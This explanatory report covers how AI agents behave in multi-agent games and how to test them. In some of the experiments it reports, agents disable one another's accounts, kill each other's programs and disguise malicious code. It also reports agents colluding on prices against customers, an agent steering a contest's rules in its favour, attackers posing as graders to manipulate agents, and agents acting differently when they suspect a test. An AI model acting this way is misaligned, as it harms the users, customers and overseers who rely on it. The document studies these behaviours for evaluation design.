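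All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic classified how each episode ended:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one gave up
- by truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
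- not at all within the four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In many of the successful episodes the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that they had conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in.

The final outcome doesn't show how much damage the agents did before reaching it. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked the other agents out, then restored access and made peace. Anthropic observes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner but aren't necessarily better at coordinating. A tester should therefore record what the agents did to one another as well as how the episode ended.

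A test with only hostile counterparts would be misleading here. If an intruder were changing the program, cutting off the intruder's access would be a sensible defence and a tester would count it as a success, but doing the same to a colleague's agent is sabotage. To find out whether an agent can tell the difference, a tester could run the same server task twice, once with a second authorised agent and once with an intruder that behaves the same way at first. Mythos 5's record of truces is encouraging for the first version, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse a truce with an intruder.

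A truce doesn't satisfy everyone either. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The two losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, so those users didn't get what they had asked for. The third user did, partly because that user's agent had influenced the rules.

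Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the game. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings when they had no direct channel. Such agents would do very well on a measure like SelfMatch even though their customers paid more, because it counts only the players' own points.

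### Liars and lone dissenters

Anthropic also used separate tasks to test whether agents trusted too much or too little. In the first, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. The agent was not told that one scout lied at a fixed rate, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

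In the second task, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. The group could succeed only if agents disclosed these facts and the others believed them over the apparent consensus. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

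Anthropic points out that making agents generally more or less suspicious would improve one result and worsen the other. A listener that distrusted every unusual report would be harder to fool in the first task but would ignore the well-informed dissenter in the second. Mythos 5 led on both, so it can't have succeeded just by being more trusting or more wary than the other models. The second task also depends on whether agents volunteer what they know, so a low score there isn't always a failure of trust.

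## Whether agents act differently when they take the counterpart for a program or a test

An agent that can tell a lying scout from an honest one may also notice that its trading partner is a ten-line script. If it treats scripts differently from real partners, a test with a script is a poor guide to how it will behave with real ones. The same problem arises if the agent suspects that the deal is a test. Economists have found that people, too, often play differently when they know their opponent is a program.

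### People against programs

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments in which people played against computer programs. People were generally more selfish towards programs than towards other people, and played closer to what game theory recommends. In public-goods games, they contributed about half as much. They often learned to exploit a program, even one that reacted to their moves, although the most sophisticated programs sometimes beat them.

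But replacing a person with a program usually changes several things at once. About half the studies used programs that followed an equilibrium strategy, which people rarely do exactly, and most studies told subjects the program's rule. In one experimental asset market, mispricing fell by half when the other traders were programs known to follow the equilibrium strategy. Subjects no longer had to guess what the other traders would do, which would affect a sensible trader's decisions regardless of their attitude toward programs.

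Two experiments in the review separate what people believe about an opponent from what the opponent does. Farjam and Kirchkamp ran asset markets in which every trader was human, but told only one group this. Price bubbles were smaller in the group that thought programs might be trading too, so the belief alone changed behaviour. Chen and colleagues put people in a matching market with either 39 other people or 39 programs that copied those people's choices, and found no difference. The effect of knowing that an opponent is a program therefore depends on the game.

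Who gets the program's earnings can also matter. Yamakawa and Okano found that people contributed more to a public good when some of the other subjects received the money that programs earned. An AI agent's future counterparts will mostly be programs acting for somebody, so a test prompt that reads only "you are playing against a program" omits a detail that matters, at least to people.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found in nine experiments that people were less inclined to cooperate with an AI agent than with a person. It also found that participants trusted the AI to cooperate, so mistrust doesn't explain the difference.

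An average cooperation rate can hide such a difference. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot or another person. Once they could exchange messages, they cooperated no less with the chatbot than with a person. But their most common strategy was tit-for-tat against a person and unconditional cooperation against the chatbot.

### Lying about the opponent

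March left out experiments that deceived their subjects, because experimental economics has a rule against deception. Subjects who learn that experimenters lie may stop believing the instructions, including those about payment, and then the experimenter can't know what game they think they are playing. Deception in one laboratory can also spoil another's experiments if both recruit from the same students. Many psychologists accept deception when the question is important, no honest design would answer it, and the experimenter tells subjects the truth afterwards.

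*When Trust Collides* (2025) described participants' counterpart as a rule-based program, a language model or a real person, but it was always a language model. Because the same model played under all three descriptions, the researchers could attribute differences in how people treated it to the description.

Honest designs can come close to this, as with the programs that copied human choices, or when people are told truthfully that they may be facing a program. Normann and Sternberg (2021) compared markets where people knew whether an algorithm was present with markets where they were unsure. They found no significant difference in collusion, although people seemed to see algorithms as more disruptive. March also describes an ultimatum-game experiment in which Winter and Zamir first hid the programs from their subjects, then repeated the experiment with the programs revealed and got much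 the same results.

If researchers lie to a language model about its opponent, later models could learn that the opponent in a game prompt is often not what the prompt claims. A model usually starts each test with no memory of the last one, but researchers publish their prompts and transcripts, and developers may train later models on them.

### Telling a model whom it faces

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players are rational and expect the others to be, they all name 0. People typically name a number between 22 and 33. Each model played 50 times under each of three descriptions of its opponents: humans, other AI models, and AI models like itself.

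Twenty-one of the 28 models gave clearly lower numbers against AI models than against humans. Their median number was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models, and the average gap was 15.6 points. Kim selected these 21 because they showed such a gap. Including the other seven lowers the average to about 12 points, which is still large for a change of a few words. Describing the AI opponents as "like you" made little further difference.

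Kim interprets the gap as a sign of self-awareness. It could also come from training data that describes how people play, since 20 is the right answer if the average is 30. In that case the models were right to adjust. But if a tester uses a script that imitates people and calls it an AI model, a model that acts on that description will name 0 and probably lose.

In Kim's game, nearly all the models' adjustments went in the same direction. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found much less consistent effects on cooperation. Pairs of models played a 20-round public-goods game in which each player received 10 points a round and could contribute any number of them. The researchers told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. The first study repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for the model's reasoning.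 The second used reworded prompts without the repetition or the request for reasoning. The table shows how much each model's average contribution changed when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Both told to favour the common good, first study | Same, second study | Both told to favour their own points, first study | Same, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
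| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, the supposed copies contributed less when told to favour the common good and more when told to favour themselves. In the second study, the average size of the change, over all four models and nine combinations of instructions, fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and several changes reversed direction, though Long and Teplica describe the effect as slightly less pronounced.

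A third study put four real copies of a model together. When told to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to nearly 2.5 points more if it knew that the others were copies, whereas in the first study it had given slightly less. The group size and whether the description was true had both changed, so either might explain the reversal. The opponent's name clearly can affect a model's play, but these results don't allow a tester to predict by how much or in which direction.

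### Cooperation between copies

A model that believes it faces a copy of itself has a reason to cooperate that it wouldn't have with a stranger. If the copy reasons in the same way, the two will probably either both cooperate or both defect. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason. It is under *evidential decision theory*, which treats the model's choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. *Causal decision theory* considers only the effects of a choice, so it recommends defecting in a single round even against an exact copy.

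Suppose the counterpart makes the same choice with probability b and the opposite choice otherwise. With the usual payoffs, an evidential reasoner expects

3b from cooperating, and b + 5(1 − b) = 5 − 4b from defecting

Cooperating is better when b is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If the reasoner instead assumes that a counterpart that doesn't match its choice will defect, cooperating still earns 3b but defecting always earns 1, so the threshold falls to a third.

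Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models reason like this. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 per cent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, and the model went back to defecting above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

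Each rate comes from only ten samples, so ten cooperations out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 69 per cent. But a change from zero cooperations in ten to ten in ten is far too large to be chance.

In their written reasoning, the models usually mentioned their own gain and hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players. A one-round game normally gives a player no selfish reason to cooperate, but a game between copies does. Testers who want to measure regard for others should therefore avoid describing the counterpart as a copy or similar. The same reasoning may also help explain why, in the tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly cooperated with a copy but defected against a script from the first round.

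Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told that a score existed but wasn't available. Mentioning similarity can therefore change the result of a test without giving the model any useful information about the counterpart.

### Famous games and famous strategies

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma. A model tested on this game may repeat what textbooks recommend instead of working out what to do, and then act differently in a real deal that has the same incentives but doesn't look like the textbook example.

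Renaming the moves does little to disguise the game. In Affonso's study, the prompts used arbitrary letters for the moves and referred only to "another player", but the payoffs were still the usual prisoner's dilemma values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, then defected in every tenth round. It may have learned this pattern from textbooks or worked it out from the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on similar textbooks but cooperated in 57 per cent of tenth rounds, so familiarity with the game doesn't determine how a model plays it.

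Evidence is mixed on whether changing the story changes how agents play. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, gave four older models the classic story about two arrested suspects, and mention earlier work in which a different story had little or no effect. By contrast, GPT-4o's play against always-cooperate changed completely when Backmann and colleagues made the game about a signed contract. But the contract also gave GPT-4o a promise to keep, so the change doesn't show that it had failed to recognise the game.

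Testers could separate recognition from reasoning by changing the numbers in two ways:

- Multiply every payoff by 7 and add 4, so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 39, 25, 11 and 4, and use a new story. The incentives are the same, so a model that plays differently was probably influenced by the familiar numbers or story.
- Keep the prisoners' story but give both players 2 points whenever exactly one defects. Cooperating now earns more whatever the counterpart does, so a model that still defects is probably repeating what it has read.

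Unfamiliar numbers may also cause mistakes in arithmetic, so testers should ask the models comprehension questions, as Fontana and colleagues did.

Well-known scripts present a similar problem. An agent that recognises tit-for-tat can play the known best response, which reveals little about how it treats a partner it can't identify. A tester can instead use an unnamed rule, such as defecting whenever the agent has defected at least twice in the last five rounds. The tester can still calculate the best reply, but the agent can't recall it from memory.

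### An attacker that posed as the test

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attacker itself used the idea of a test. The paper prints one of the attacker's messages for each of the four games. In three of these messages, the attacker pretended to speak for whoever was running the game. It posed as a proctor who limited the permitted bids, posed as a grading system that penalised haggling, and sent a fake technical notice about a fault in how the game recorded pledges. In the fourth, it spoke as an ordinary player but gave a false account of how the game was scored.

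In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues sort the attacker's messages into 21 groups. In about six, the attacker claimed the authority of a benchmark or evaluation, and in about four others it posed as another kind of official, such as an auditor or a marketplace's compliance office. Many of the rest were ordinary bargaining, such as opening with a very low price or pressing for a quick decision. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that the agent reads). But they label four groups as injected or hijacked instructions and don't say how much of the attacker's profit came from each group.

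The claims about a test may have convinced the agent because it really was in one. If it believed that a grader would mark it down for haggling, it had a sensible reason to accept a bad price. Such an agent might still refuse to sell below cost when its owner's money was at stake, or a forged notice from a marketplace might fool it just as easily. Wang and colleagues didn't test what the agents believed, so their results don't show which is more likely.

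A follow-up experiment could run the attack in three versions. The attacker would claim to speak for a benchmark in the first and for a marketplace in the second. The third would repeat the first, except that the agent would be instructed that official notices never arrive through the chat. If the agent lost as much in the second version as in the first, it would be trusting official-sounding messages in general, which would matter in real use. If it lost money only in the first, the original test would have overstated the danger. A fair comparison would need a new search for each version, because an attacker tuned to one claim may not use another well.

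### Suspecting a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It can distort results in either direction. Suppose an agent would cheat in 20 per cent of real deals, recognises 60 per cent of tests, and never cheats when it recognises one. The tester will see it cheat in only 8 per cent of test deals. An agent that accepts bad deals only to please a grader will look worse in the test than in use. A tester can't correct for either error without knowing how often the agent recognises a test and what it does then.

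Long and Teplica found signs of suspicion by accident. Their first study repeated the rules every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 remarked on the reminders in 41 of some 18,000 rounds. In one game it counted them up to the seventh. Even so, the researchers worried that the repetition might have made the models wary even when they didn't mention it, and dropped it from the second study.

An agent's written reasoning probably understates its suspicion that it is being tested. The DeepSeek model's text often left out words about punishment that its internal activity contained, and the same could be true of thoughts about being in a test. Asking the model afterwards isn't a good solution, because the question suggests that something was artificial. A more reliable method is to make the same task more or less realistic and see whether the agent's choices change. This measures the effect on behaviour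 directly, but can't show whether the agent recognised a test or reacted to the added detail.

### What each remedy costs

Testers can disguise the test as ordinary work. The most convincing disguise is a real transaction, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, but arranging one takes a lot of work and yields few deals. A made-up business deal takes less work, but the agent may consider things that a points table leaves out, such as its owner's reputation, so the tester can no longer calculate the best reply. A disguise may also fail without the tester noticing, and it becomes less useful once it is published.

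The opposite approach is to tell the agent what it faces. This is honest, and the results no longer depend on how well each agent guesses. However, March points out that people who are told a program's strategy may copy it because they take it for the correct way to play. A language model might do the same. GPT-5.2's defections against a script also suggest that a model may treat exploiting a declared program as acceptable. A truthful description therefore best suits tests of agents that will deal with known programs once deployed, such as a shop's automatic pricing system.

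Testers can vary the description of the counterpart to see how much it matters. With three descriptions, four scripts and thirty ten-round games for each combination, the test takes 3,600 moves for each model and prompt layout. If the agent plays the same way under all three descriptions, the tester can be more confident that the result doesn't depend on what the agent thinks it is facing. But some of the descriptions will be false, which raises the problem of deception again.

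Testers can avoid deceiving an agent about its counterpart by telling it the true odds of meeting a program and varying those odds. Andreoni and Miller told people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma how likely they were to meet a program that played tit-for-tat, and people cooperated more when the chance was higher. A tester could likewise tell an agent that it has a 10 per cent chance of facing a script in one set of games and a 90 per cent chance in another, assign counterparts at those odds, and compare how the agent plays against the same script in both sets.

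Most games in the first set don't involve the script, so the tester has to run about 300 to get thirty that do, compared with about 33 in the second set. But the agent chooses its opening move before it has seen its counterpart do anything, so the tester can use all the games in both sets for that move.
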